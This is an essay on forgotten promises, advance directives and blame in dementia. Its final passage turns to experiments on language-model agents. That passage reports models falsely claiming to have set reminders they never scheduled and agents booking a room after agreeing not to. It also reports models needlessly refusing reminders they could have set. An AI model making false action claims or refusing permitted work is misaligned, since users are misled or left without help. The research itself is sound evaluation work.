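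Dr B.'s case is good evidence that a person with Alzheimer's disease can value something, but weaker evidence that such a person can acquire a *new* value. He had been a scientist all his working life, so Dworkin could say that an old value had survived in fragments. Sabat also worked with Dr B. on the project while observing him, so some of Dr B.'s enthusiasm may have been for Sabat's company.

Jaworska's conclusion fits the usual course of the disease, which damages the hippocampus early. Patients can therefore lose track of their recent lives while keeping much of their ability to care about things and feel pride or shame.

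Jaworska answers the argument from autonomy by saying that having values matters more than being able to act on them without help. Suppose a man with dementia badly wants a new truck and doesn't see that buying it would use up money he wants his grandchildren to have. Someone who talks him out of buying it is helping him act on his values. His concern for his grandchildren carries more of his authority than his instruction to buy the truck.

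The same distinction could settle Ruth's case without overruling anyone. She says she wants to stay in the house, but the reason she gives is the birds. A care home near her son, with a garden and a feeder she could fill herself, might honour both her directive and what she says every day about the birds. Her son would have to show her the home to find out whether she accepts it.

Harold may also have a stable value. If he tells each of his children what that child hopes to hear, perhaps he cares about not being a burden to them. His answers would then be evidence of that concern, but not much evidence of where he wants to live.

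### Carter on authenticity

Carter constructs a reply to this on Dworkin's behalf. A man who takes a powerful hallucinogenic drug may express values that conflict sharply with his character, and afterwards he wouldn't want anyone to hold him to them. If dementia alters the mind as the drug does, Ruth's concern for birds might have all the features of a value and still not be authentically hers.

Carter agrees that authenticity is what matters, and would make it the only principle for deciding on another person's behalf. But she rejects the view, which she attributes to Dworkin, that a value is authentic only if it belongs to a coherent life story. At eighteen she sang in a band and was sure that her life would be incomplete without a career in music. She later dropped the idea, and nobody would say that this makes her present values inauthentic. Dworkin might allow such changes as long as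 the person can trace how one set of values led to the next. Carter replies that the onset of dementia can be traced in the same way, as another chapter of the story. If Dworkin requires stricter consistency, she argues, hardly anyone achieves it, and some people ought not to, such as a white supremacist who meets evidence against his beliefs.

Carter borrows a different test from the philosopher John Christman, under which an attitude is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it in a variety of circumstances. Christman requires that the person can reflect adequately, which would exclude Margo. But he also says that the reflection need not actually happen, and Carter concludes that other people can do it for Margo. They look at what she says and does over time, form a picture of her settled disposition, and ask whether she would feel alienated from the attitude.

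The result depends on which Margo the doctors imagine. Margo as she was before the disease would reject her present life, as the directive shows. Carter says they should imagine Margo as she is today, but able to reflect. Because her dementia is permanent, it has to be part of every situation they consider. Delirium is different because it passes. Dworkin describes a Jehovah's Witness who begs for a blood transfusion while delirious, though his faith forbids it. Carter thinks the plea is probably inauthentic, because the man would reject it once the delirium passed. Margo's contentment won't pass in this way, so Carter would have the doctors treat her.

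Carter considers the objection that a Margo who could reflect might start to worry again about the shape of her whole life. She grants that this is conceivable but dismisses it too quickly, on the ground that Margo shows no sign of such worry. Carter refuses to imagine Margo without dementia because this could never happen, but a Margo who had dementia and could reflect again could never exist either. A better reason for starting from the present Margo is that she is the one who will live or die depending on the decision.

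Margo could also be happy without wishing to go on living, since someone can be in a good mood all day without having any attitude to next year. Carter takes persistent contentment as evidence of a settled disposition to go on living, which may be reasonable when a harmless treatment would save Margo's life. But Ruth provides much stronger evidence, because she says what she wants and why.

Carter's account is valuable largely because of how it treats the reasons behind a directive. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation for two reasons: she didn't want to live with dementia, and she didn't want anyone to break her ribs for a tiny chance of survival. Her present contentment undermines the first reason, but nothing suggests that she minds pain any less than before, so the refusal should stand. Doctors can't make this judgement from a directive that lists only the refused treatments, which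 has the same weakness as a note that omits the reason for a plan. In *Still There*, Carter recommends that directives be mandatory, detailed and open to being overruled.

Ruth's son should therefore ask why she wanted to live near him. If she wanted to see more of him, and still brightens when he comes in, that part of her directive still carries her authority. Neither of Harold's answers shows that he has changed his mind, so his directive still applies unless his behaviour shows that he has. Of the four approaches, only Carter's gives Ruth's steadiness and Harold's inconsistency the different weights they seem to deserve and still uses the directives they signed.

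Relying on interpretation also gives the interpreter a great deal of power. In her work as a carer, Carter often heard relatives say "That's not him really", and she was struck by how certain they were. Interpreters can also misread behaviour. *Broadening and deepening the understanding of agency in dementia* (van der Byl Williams and Zeilig, 2022), a survey, describes work that treats a patient's emotions, or the way her muscles tense under restraint, as expressions of what she wants. But it cites Sabat's warning that dementia may affect how people move, so taking their movements at face value can hide what they are trying to do.

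Some writers think interpreters should look beyond the patient's present state of mind. The psychiatrist Julian Hughes regards a person as an embodied agent with a place in a history and a culture, and rejects the view, derived from Locke, that a person is just a series of connected psychological states. On Hughes's view, Ruth's decades of indifference to birds and her present devotion to them belong to the same woman, so interpreters cannot dismiss either as somebody else's.

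### When a directive meets resistance

Doctors can follow a directive that refuses treatment by withholding it, but to follow one that requests an action, they may have to overpower the person who wrote it. In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who had requested euthanasia in writing. In the nursing home she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it wasn't time yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when she moved during the procedure, relatives held her. A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019. The following year the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such a written request from a patient who can no longer express her wishes.

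Like Harold, this woman gave different answers at different times. Her directive made it harder to decide what to do, because in it she asked for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. That gave a say to the later person whose judgement the directive was supposed to replace. On Dworkin's view, her spoken answers counted for little by then. But even someone who agrees with him could think that a signed directive entitles a doctor to withhold an antibiotic without entitling anyone to hold the patient down.

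### How consistent are stated preferences?

Carter's approach works only if people with dementia have settled preferences that others can find. In one study, interviewers questioned 51 people with cognitive impairment twice within a week. Those with mild to moderate impairment (scores of 13 to 26 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test on which healthy people score near the maximum) answered consistently about their preferences and about how much they took part in decisions. *Shared decision‐making on a 'life‐and‐care plan' in long‐term care facilities* cites work by Whitlatch which found that people become worse at answering factual questions after the early stages of dementia, but their ability to answer questions about preferences remains more stable.

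In *The consistency of self-reported preferences for everyday living*, van Haitsma, Abbott and colleagues studied how much inconsistency is normal. They asked 37 nursing-home residents, not all of whom had dementia, and 50 university students to rate the importance of various everyday preferences, then repeated the questions a week later. The residents, whose average age was 82, gave exactly the same rating on a four-point scale 65.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.3% when the researchers reduced the scale to "important" or "not important". Preferences about personal care were more stable than those about leisure.

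Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If a resident calls 80% of the items important each time but chooses them at random, her two sets of answers will still agree on

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

or 68% of the items. The residents did better than that, but 87.3% is less impressive than it first looks.

Carey, Heid and Van Haitsma (2018), in *Preferences for everyday living*, followed 255 nursing-home residents for three months. They grouped the residents as having little or no impairment, mild impairment or moderate impairment. The groups did not differ significantly in how important they rated their preferences, and the ratings did not change significantly over the period. These comparisons used averages, so some residents' ratings could have risen while others' fell. They also don't cover severe dementia.

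Longer studies lose the most impaired participants, whose answers matter most to this question. One study in Massachusetts began with 116 people with cognitive impairment, but only 27 completed all three assessments, the last about three years after the first. Those who dropped out had been more impaired at the start. Those who remained gave mostly stable ratings of how important their preferences were, though making their own choices became more important to them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Relatives who rated the same preferences on the participants' behalf increasingly underestimated how much company mattered to participants as the impairment worsened. This is a reason for caution about relying on other people to work out what a patient wants.

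All of these studies concern everyday matters such as when to get up. Margo's case is about whether to prolong life, and views on that seem less settled, even in other groups. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they gave to extending life was stable in 33 of 54 participants (61%), compared with at least 80% for each of five other preferences, such as being comfortable and remaining independent. A single conversation or signature is therefore poor evidence of what a patient thinks about life-saving treatment.

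A person's answer can change and still be reliable. *Development of a Quantitative Preference Instrument for Person-Centered Dementia Care* notes that some researchers expect reliable preferences to stay the same, while van Haitsma and others expect them to shift with a person's circumstances. Harold might reasonably prefer company in winter and his garden in June. But little in his life changes between his daughter's visit and his son's. To learn whether his answer changes because of who is asking, someone with no stake in the outcome could ask him on several days, naming the home first on some days and the house first on others.

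Ruth, like H.M., can't copy an answer she has forgotten, so her repeating it on thirty mornings is better evidence that she means it than the same repetition would be from a student who wants to seem consistent. She might still be repeating a habitual phrase. Asking her in different words, or telling her that a neighbour has offered to feed the birds, would help to show whether she is.

### Confabulation

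Suppose Harold's daughter asks what he did yesterday, and he says that he and his brother looked through brochures and chose a home with a bowling green. His brother never came. Like many patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, Harold is confabulating, which means filling a gap in memory with something false that he believes. Confabulation also occurs in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers attribute it partly to a failure of checking, in which the patient accepts a memory from another time, or a plausible idea, that most people would reject.

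Severe memory loss makes a person's reports about the past much less reliable. Harold has only his failed memory to tell him whether the brother came yesterday. An avowal, such as a statement of what someone values, doesn't depend on memory in this way. If Ruth says that she has fed the birds since she was a girl, she is wrong, and her son can correct her, but his correction doesn't falsify her statement that somebody has to feed them now.

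Confabulation can still affect an avowal by supplying false reasons for it. Suppose Ruth says one day that she must stay in the house because her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home at six. She makes up her mind, as Moran describes, by considering what she takes to be the facts, so a false memory can lead her to a conclusion she wouldn't otherwise reach. Her wish to be there at six is sincere, but her son can learn little from it about where she would want to live if she knew she was a widow. If on other days she gives the birds as her reason and never mentions her husband, her son can give more weight to what she says on those days.

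People with healthy memories also invent reasons. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These explanations were false as accounts of the original choice, but the participants may have come to like the face they were describing.

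## On what grounds do others hold a person to words they have forgotten?

Ruth tells her son every morning that the birds need feeding, so he doesn't have to remind her of what she wants. But when someone forgets a promise, the person waiting for him to keep it may be the only one who remembers it. Suppose the man with amnesia told his daughter Anna at noon that he would ring at six, his alarm failed, and it is now half past six. Anna may think he still owes her a call. She may ring to remind him, be angry with him, or think his wife, Mary, should have made sure he rang. These are all ways of holding him to his word, but they need different justifications. For example, it can be right to remind him even if it would be unfair to blame him.

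### What he still owes

Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, describes three marks of an obligation. First, it can make sense to do something just because one is obliged to, even if there is no other reason to do it. Second, an obligation excludes some considerations, so someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend doesn't weigh the attractions of a later invitation. Third, it is normally appropriate for someone who breaks a promise to feel guilty and for others to blame them, although Owens allows for excuses such as severe depression.

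If Anna rings her father at half past six and says, "You promised to ring me", he has a reason to talk to her that he didn't know about a minute earlier. It would make sense for him to turn off the television for that reason alone, without considering which he would enjoy more. He might also say sorry. But his memory loss gives him an excuse that most people lack, so he can owe her the call without deserving blame for missing it.

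Owens gives the example of a man who promises to have lunch with a friend and later, perhaps having forgotten this, promises to help John move house at the same time. The man ought to help John, who can't move without him, but he still owes his friend an explanation and perhaps a free lunch. If forgetting had cancelled the first promise, he would have nothing to explain.

Amnesia prevents a person from keeping a promise only until someone tells him about it. This limits the objection that nobody can have an obligation to do what he can't do. Owens himself says that when nature makes a promise impossible to keep, it relieves guilt in a way that having something more important to do does not. A landslide that cuts the telephone line makes the call impossible whatever Anna says to her father. If he has forgotten the call, he may have had no way of knowing about it at six, but once someone tells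 him at half past, he can still give her the news she was waiting for.

This conclusion doesn't depend on Owens's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of promising differ over whether the obligation comes from the speaker's own declaration, a social convention, the expectations he has raised or a joint commitment. None of these normally disappears when he forgets. He has already made the declaration, and a convention of promising would be of little use if forgetting released people from their promises. His forgetting doesn't change Anna's expectations, and he can't end a joint commitment alone. As with Scanlon's view, the expectation theory supports the conclusion less securely if Anna never expected a call.

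### Why only Anna can release him

Owens also imagines a friend who volunteers to be best man at a wedding even though he will be spending the year in Australia. The groom asks how he will manage it, but the friend insists. If the friend later tries to back out, the groom may or may not have a duty to let him off, but "release is needed otherwise the promise binds". The friend can't get out of the promise by saying that the groom should never have accepted it. Likewise, Anna's father can't get out of the call by pointing out that she knew he would forget, provided his promise was valid when he made it.

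One explanation, dating back to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, is that a promise transfers a right. Before noon the father had the right to decide whether to ring, and afterwards Anna had it. On this view, forgetting the promise doesn't give him back the right, just as forgetting that he had sold his car wouldn't make it his again.

In *Does a Promise Transfer a Right?*, Owens (2024) argues that even an improved version of this theory fails because of a difficulty raised by David Hume. He bases promising on what he calls an authority interest. A review of his earlier book, *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains this as an interest in having the breach count as a wrong, rather than in getting what someone promised. Anna may not much want a call tonight, but she has a say in whether her father would wrong her by not making it. She gives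 up that say if she tells him he needn't bother, but she doesn't lose it because he forgets.

Anna's silence doesn't release him either, but since he will never learn of the promise unless she mentions it, the result is much the same. She therefore has more power than she would over someone with a normal memory. Like the nephew with his forged note, she could also "remind" him of a promise he never made. When much is at stake, it is safer for a third person to know what he promised. (Who may cancel a commitment is a practical question for AI agents too, and researchers have tested it.)

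A promise *to* someone with severe memory loss raises the opposite problem. Suppose Anna promises her father, in the last stage of dementia, that she will never move him away from Mary. He can neither accept the promise nor release her from it. In *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, Albrecht (2018) considers people who feel bound by promises they made at a grave. She takes theories on which a promise binds only if the other person consents to it, and extends them to promises made by proxy and promises to oneself. She concludes that we can make promises to people who are absent in this way if we are responsible for their moral and personal development.

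That condition fits a parent's promise to a baby more easily than Anna's promise to her father. Anna is responsible for his care, but less naturally described as responsible for his development. If her promise does bind her, she can't get out of it by asking him on a bad day whether he minds. She may still be justified in breaking it, for instance if Mary becomes too ill to live with him, but on Owens's account she would still owe him something, such as frequent visits to Mary.

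### When he is to blame

*On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (Bernecker, 2018) begins with the view that people can usually be blamed for what they do only if they control it and are aware of doing it. Anna's father met neither condition at six o'clock.

Philosophers often trace such failures back to an earlier choice. Bernecker compares two men who have forgotten their partners' birthdays. One has never done so before, while the other does it often and knows, or could know, that he does. The second man is more to blame because he should have set a reminder while he still remembered the date.

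By this test, someone who knows he has amnesia can be easier to blame than someone with a good memory. Bernecker discusses a mother, Jill, who leaves her sleeping baby in a hot car while she collects her son from school, gets into a long dispute there and forgets about the baby. If her memory had never failed her in anything important, she had no reason to distrust it, and it is hard to find an earlier fault that explains why she is to blame for forgetting. If Anna's father knows that he forgets, he has every reason to distrust his memory, and she can blame him for what he did at noon if he couldn't be bothered to set an alarm. She can't blame him if he doesn't know, because he had no reason to think he needed one.

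Other philosophers hold that forgetting can deserve blame without any earlier fault, if it expresses a lack of concern. Most people would be hurt if a partner forgot their birthday, because they would take it as a sign that they mattered little. But Anna's father has severe amnesia and forgets everything within half an hour, so forgetting her call does not show that he cares little for her. Bernecker points out that someone also shows disregard if he neither admits the lapse nor apologises when he learns of it. If Anna tells her father that she waited in all evening and he shrugs, she can reasonably blame him for that.

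Trakas, in *Mnemonic agency?*, adds that people have some control even at the moment of remembering, because they can check a memory against other things they know or ask someone else. She thinks it is therefore generally reasonable to hold people responsible for memory errors, but acknowledges that brain dysfunction may severely limit this control. A patient who is able to check his diary may still be unable to tell when he needs to.

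The telephone call can go wrong in several ways, and they affect the obligation and the blame differently.

| What happened before six | Does he still owe Anna a call? | Who is to blame if it doesn't come? |
|---|---|---|
| He set the alarm, but it failed | Yes | Nobody |
| He knew he would forget, but didn't bother with an alarm | Yes | He is, for his choice at noon |
| He doesn't know that he forgets, and refused an alarm | Yes | Probably nobody |
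| Mary agreed to remind him, then went out for no good reason | Yes | Mary |
| Anna told Mary at four that he needn't ring | No | Nobody |

Mary has a duty to Anna in the fourth case because she made her own promise. If she had only overheard the conversation at lunch, her husband's promise would not by itself oblige her to do anything. She might still remind him out of kindness, or because she knows he would want to keep his word.

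### Holding a person in his identity

Relatives often remind a patient of a promise for reasons that have little to do with its practical purpose. Anna could easily ask Mary how her father's scan went. She may want him to ring because he has always rung when he said he would, and she doesn't want him to lose that.

Lindemann (2009), in *Holding One Another (Well, Wrongly, Clumsily) in a Time of Dementia*, calls this holding a person in their identity. She uses "identity" to mean the stories that a person and others use to make sense of who that person is, including stories about important acts, relationships and commitments. Families tell such stories about a child before the child can tell any, and treat the child accordingly. She thinks that when dementia makes it harder for someone to hold on to these stories, close relatives have a special responsibility to do so, because strangers don't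 know the stories well enough.

Others can go wrong in holding a person to forgotten words. Lindemann requires the stories they tell about the person to be true, so if Anna's father was never reliable, it is no use telling him that he always kept his word. The stories must also give events their proper weight. One lie does not make a colleague a liar, and a failed alarm does not make a man someone who lets his daughter down. Usually the stories must leave room for change too. Lindemann imagines a sister who was always well dressed and now has Alzheimer's disease. Her family may have to help her dress and get used to a more relaxed standard. Similarly, Anna can help her father ring her at six, but she would be wrong to hold him now to an old promise to drive his grandchildren to the coast every summer.

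Lindemann's main example is a grandmother in a nursing home who is no longer quite sure who her visitors are. When her son is about to leave, she calls him by three names in a row, tells him to sit down and scratches his head, as she did when he was younger. Lindemann calls this clumsy holding. The grandmother can't keep the stories straight, but she still treats him as her son, and Lindemann regards this as a genuine exercise of moral agency. Affection needs less memory than a claim to a promise, however. The grandmother could comfort her son after forgetting his name, but she could hardly insist that he keep a promise she didn't know he had made.

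### What makes a patient seem like the same person

Locke's account of personal identity might lead us to expect that relatives stop seeing a patient as the person they knew once he loses his memories. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) tested this by surveying 248 people from online support groups for patients' friends and families. Of these respondents, 74% described a spouse or partner. Among the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that mainly affects movement.

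The relatives rated the patients' symptoms and how far various traits had changed, and answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest or unfeeling, had the greatest effect on perceived identity, and ALS had the least. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed after accounting for the others. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73, so relatives who reported one standard deviation more moral change tended to report 0.73 standard deviations more change in identity. Loss of language had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

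The comparison somewhat favours morality because Strohminger and Nichols measured moral change with fifteen traits but memory loss with a single rating. A rough measure of a symptom can make its influence look weaker than it is. Relatives who join support groups and finish a long questionnaire may also differ from those who don't. Still, the gap between the two influences is wide, and it helps explain why a wife may keep reminding her husband of what he promised after he has forgotten most of their life together.

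Whether a man still seems like the same person to his family doesn't settle what he owes. Suppose frontotemporal dementia has made him so cold that his wife feels she is living with a stranger. He still owes his brother the £500 he borrowed before he became ill. How much he seems like himself is a better guide to whether anyone will bother to remind him of the debt, and the survey found that relationships had deteriorated more where patients seemed less like themselves.

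### When truthfulness may give way

Reminding someone of a promise means telling him the truth about his past, and this can do more harm than good. The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote about Mr Q, a former janitor at a boarding school, who mistook his nursing home for the school and spent his days checking its doors and windows. The Sisters who ran the home gave him keys to some closets and encouraged him to lock up at night.

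In *Dementia, Truthfulness, and Respecting Agency*, Kennett and Matthews argue that the Sisters were right, and not just because they kept him happy. They draw on the philosopher David Velleman's view that people can act only if they can make sense of what they are doing. Someone who walks into a room and forgets why he came in stops until he works it out. Dementia makes such interruptions more and more frequent. Mr Q could still act with a purpose because the building fitted his idea of who he was, and the Sisters supported that ability by giving him the keys.

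*Respecting agency in dementia care* (Matthews and Kennett, 2021) limits the argument to patients who keep a fairly stable picture of themselves. The argument works best for people like Mr Q, who hold false beliefs without any sense that something is wrong. If a patient keeps asking where his wife is, he already suspects that things don't fit, and carers who tell him she will be here soon may be deceiving someone who is trying to find out the truth.

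Lindemann would probably have reservations about the keys, since she thinks it is very rarely good to hold people in identities that are not theirs, and Mr Q was no longer a janitor. But the Sisters were also responding to the fact that he was a conscientious man who liked to see a building safely locked. If he promised to lock up, they could take him at his word and then check the doors themselves.

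None of this justifies inventing promises. A carer who says, "You promised the doctor you'd have a bath", when he made no such promise, is using his conscientiousness to get him to do what she wants. He might accept it as readily as he accepts the keys, but she is not helping him make sense of anything he was already trying to do. If he did make the promise, the same words may be a good reminder.

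### Marriage vows

Spouses promise to stay faithful in sickness and in health, but dementia may leave only one of them able to remember the promise. In 2007, the family of Sandra Day O'Connor, a retired U.S. Supreme Court justice, said that her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, had fallen in love with another woman at his care home. O'Connor was reportedly glad that he was content there.

If he had forgotten that he was married, she could hardly blame him for being unfaithful. She could have reminded him of his vows, but that might only have distressed him for an hour before he forgot again. She could also release him from the vow of fidelity because he owed it to her, at least on Owens's account of promising. Their legal marriage did not depend on his remembering the wedding.

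A spouse who remembers everything is in a harder position, because her partner may no longer be able to release her from her promise. Suppose Mary's husband comes to mistake her for a nurse, and she begins to see someone else. He can't tell her that he understands. She may think he would have released her, but that is easy to believe when he can't contradict her.

If Mary sees someone else, she must also decide whether to tell her husband. *Truthfulness and sense-making* (2024) opens with Chris, who has affairs and lies about them to his wife, Jo. He wrongs her even if everyone is happier as a result, because he deprives her of information she could use to decide what to do about her marriage. Mary's husband can no longer use the information this way, and he would hear it as news each time she told him. This is a reason not to tell him, but it doesn't affect whether she is free to see someone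 else.

### Contracts and attorneys

The law can require someone else to perform a person's obligation, whether or not that person remembers it. In England and Wales, a contract someone makes while they have mental capacity normally still binds them after they lose that capacity. If Ruth orders a new roof in March and can no longer manage her money by June, the roofer can still claim his fee. A contract she signs after losing capacity generally binds her too, unless the roofer knew or should have known about her condition.

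Someone then has to pay the bill. An ordinary power of attorney, which authorises one person to act for another, ends when the person who gave it loses mental capacity. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 therefore provides for a lasting power of attorney, which people set up before they lose capacity and which continues afterwards. If Ruth has given her son such a power over her finances, he can pay the roofer out of her account without waiting for her to remember the roof or agree that it needed mending.

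Ruth's son has less freedom to keep promises that are not contracts. Suppose Ruth promised her granddaughter £5,000 when she got married. The granddaughter gave nothing in return, so she normally can't sue for the money. The Act lets an attorney make gifts on customary occasions such as weddings, but only if the amount is reasonable given the size of the estate. For a larger gift, Ruth's son would have to apply to a court. He must consider her past wishes, especially any she wrote down. Her promise is evidence of those wishes, but unlike the roofer's contract, it doesn't oblige him to pay.

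An attorney cannot keep every promise on another person's behalf. The Act does not allow anyone to consent to marriage for someone else. Mary could ring Anna at six and tell her about the scan, but that would not be the call her father promised.

### Punishment for a forgotten crime

Criminal law raises a related question about acts a person has forgotten. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985 and received a death sentence. Decades later, he had several strokes, developed vascular dementia, and said he could no longer remember the killing. Under earlier decisions, a state may not execute a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding the reason for his execution.

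A federal appeals court ruled for Madison in 2017. According to the New York Times, Judge Beverly Martin held that a prisoner who is only "blindly accepting what he has been told" has no rational grasp of why the state is punishing him. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling because of strict limits on federal review of state decisions. The case later returned to the Supreme Court directly from Alabama.

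In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–3 that not remembering a crime does not by itself bar execution. Someone with no memory of an act can still understand why a state punishes him for it. But if memory loss combines with other deficits to prevent that understanding, the state may not execute him, whatever disease is responsible. The Court sent the case back to Alabama without deciding whether Madison had that understanding. By then his own lawyers had accepted that memory loss alone was not enough to bar execution, so the justices did not have to answer a determined argument that it was.

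The decision concerns responsibility for a past crime, so it bears more on blame than on what a person owes. Ruth's roofer is entitled to his money even if she can't understand the bill, but punishment loses much of its point if the prisoner can't connect it with anything he did. According to Bernecker, memory loss that is nobody's fault may reduce a person's responsibility for an earlier wrong or show that he is unfit to stand trial, but neither would apply to someone who took a pill in order to forget.

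Judge Martin's remark also applies to promises. When Anna tells her father that he promised to call, he has only her word for it. If he would agree just as readily that he had promised to give her the house, he is accepting her word blindly. If he asks what the call was about and says that the promise sounds like him, he understands why she is holding him to it, even though he still doesn't remember making it.

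### Is it unfair, or only a courtesy?

A critic might say that relatives who seriously hold a patient to words he has forgotten treat him unfairly, because from his point of view a stranger made the promise. If they are not serious, the critic might add, they are only being polite, and they use the reminders and the closet keys to pretend that he is still an agent.

It is unfair to blame a patient for forgetting if he took what precautions he could or didn't know he needed any. The charge of unfairness is much less convincing when applied to reminders. Anna's father wanted to keep his promise when he made it, and at half past six he would probably rather know about it than let her down. A reminder takes a few minutes of his time. It would be unfair to demand something that had become a heavy burden, such as the drive to the coast, but Anna ought to release anyone from a promise like that,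 however good his memory was.

The charge of pretence is harder to answer. *Truthfulness and sense-making* considers one version of it, that carers who depart from the truth act out of concern for the patient's welfare and not out of respect for his agency. This is no doubt true in many nursing homes. A carer who says "You promised" to every resident at bath time isn't treating any of them as someone who makes promises.

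One way to tell the difference is to see what happens when the patient disagrees. If Anna's father says he is too tired to talk and asks to wait until tomorrow, she can agree, argue or insist. If what he says changes what she does next, she is treating him as someone who owes her something and can ask to be excused. If she would smile and carry on the same conversation whatever he said, the critic is right about her.

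The answer also depends on the stage of the disease. While a patient still understands what a promise is, a reminder gives him the chance to keep one he made. Once he no longer understands this, he may still enjoy the telephone call, but Anna will have to make it.

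## Do language models keep the commitments they make?

Like Anna's father, a chat assistant can promise to call at six. In experiments published in 2026, researchers found that models promise things they cannot do, lose track of promises, fail to act when the time comes, and go back on what they have announced. Only some of these failures look like memory loss, and most occur while the relevant text is still in the model's context window.

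| Failure | Example | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Promising the impossible | "I'll remind you tomorrow", from a program that won't run tomorrow | A patient who doesn't know that he forgets, and refuses an alarm |
| Losing track | An agent agrees not to book a room, then books it | A patient who forgets a conversation, except that the model still has the text |
| Failing to act on cue | A model can say where the user left his cello, but doesn't mention it when he arrives | A patient who can repeat an instruction but doesn't carry it out |
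| Defecting | A player announces that it will cooperate, then doesn't | Someone with a good memory who breaks his word |

### Promising the impossible

Suppose a user writes, "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and the assistant answers, "Sure, I'll remind you at nine." If the assistant is a chat program without tools, it runs only when the user writes to it, so it won't send the reminder. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. Such a promise fails the old condition that whoever makes a promise must be able to do what they promise. Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can detect the problem as soon as they read the reply.

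A promise can be empty for three reasons. The agent may have no tool for the action ("I'll email you the summary"), it may have no way to run at the right time, or it may make the promise on behalf of a person it can't instruct ("A colleague will call you back"). Tang and colleagues also count two related errors as failures. In a false action claim, the agent says it has set a reminder when it hasn't. In an unanchored promise, the agent promises to set a reminder and has a tool for doing so, but never calls it.

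In the test, agents answered 293 requests for reminders, alerts, callbacks, later deliveries and help remembering something for next time. The agents ran on four small open-weight models (8 to 14 billion parameters, with weights anyone can download), and each model answered every request. One setup had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. Each of the other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff. All the tools were mock-ups that returned fixed results.

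With no tools and no information about what they could do, these models failed in 45.9% of their replies. They made an empty commitment in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have acted in 8.7%. In another 41.2%, they said they couldn't do what the user asked or explained how the user could do it. They failed most often when asked to remember something for next time, in 82% of replies. That figure includes replies they gave while playing a customer support agent.

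The failure rate fell to 14.8% with a scheduler, 28.8% with memory, and 23.7% with a way to reach human staff. Each tool mostly prevented the kind of failure it was suited to. For example, agents with a scheduler almost stopped making empty promises that depended on timing, but they kept making empty promises to send emails or remember preferences.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools and made no false action claims in any setup. It achieved this largely by declining, which it did in 81.6% of the replies. However, it also judged the whole experiment, including its own replies, so 4.4% may be too low.

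Models don't always use the tools they have. With a scheduler, the small models failed to make the necessary call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time. This is like the man who promises to ring his daughter but doesn't set his alarm. Tang and colleagues say that the error remains in every model, but their scheduler results don't quite support this. In the main comparison, Gemma 4 12B made no promises without the necessary call, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 1.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

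The main figure of 45.9% is also uncertain. Two people labelled 300 of the small models' replies, and they often judged a reply to be a refusal or a question when the automatic checker had counted it as an empty promise. If all these disagreements are resolved in the models' favour, the rate falls to 31.5%. The rate also depends on the choice of requests, just over half of which came from templates written for the experiment. Without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of those based on commands to voice assistants, and 12.0% of those from customer support.

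Empty commitments used to be rare in ordinary use. The team searched chat logs from 2023 and 2024, checked a sample by hand, and estimated 0.39 empty commitments per thousand replies. At that time, people seldom asked chatbots to do anything later.

### Telling a model what it cannot do

The easiest remedy is to tell the model the facts about its situation. Tang and colleagues added a short paragraph to its instructions. For an agent without tools, the paragraph began, "You run only when the user sends a message." The second remedy was a card of orders, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third used the automatic checker to examine each reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table shows how each remedy changed the small models' results, in percentage points. A needless refusal means the agent declined something it could have done.

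| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give orders | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling agents the facts about their limits nearly halved the failures of those that couldn't act later, because many of them now said they couldn't. It made no difference to agents with a scheduler, since knowing what they can't do does little to help them remember to use a tool. Giving orders worked better but made some models too cautious, and they turned down reminders they could have set.

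Rewriting looks best in the table, but the user still gets no reminder, because the rewriting step can't add the missing tool call. It only replaces a false promise with an honest admission. The same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, which may make rewriting look more effective than it is.

An empty commitment resembles unawareness of a deficit more than forgetting. When a model writes "I'll remind you at nine", the user's request is still in its context, but the model lacks accurate information about its own situation. The promise is lost later, when the conversation ends and nothing preserves it.

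### Losing track of a promise

Agents also fail to keep some promises that they could keep. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated company chat channel where several people could talk to the same assistant. In a typical episode, Alice asks, "Once the agenda is final, could you book Maple [a meeting room] for Friday?" The assistant replies that it will. The researchers wrote this reply themselves so that every model would start from the same promise.

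Other staff then chat among themselves and ask the assistant small questions. In most episodes someone also tries to cancel the booking. After one or twenty more steps, an automated message announces that the agenda is final. The assistant should then book the room if it still owes Alice the booking. Software checks whether it makes the correct tool call.

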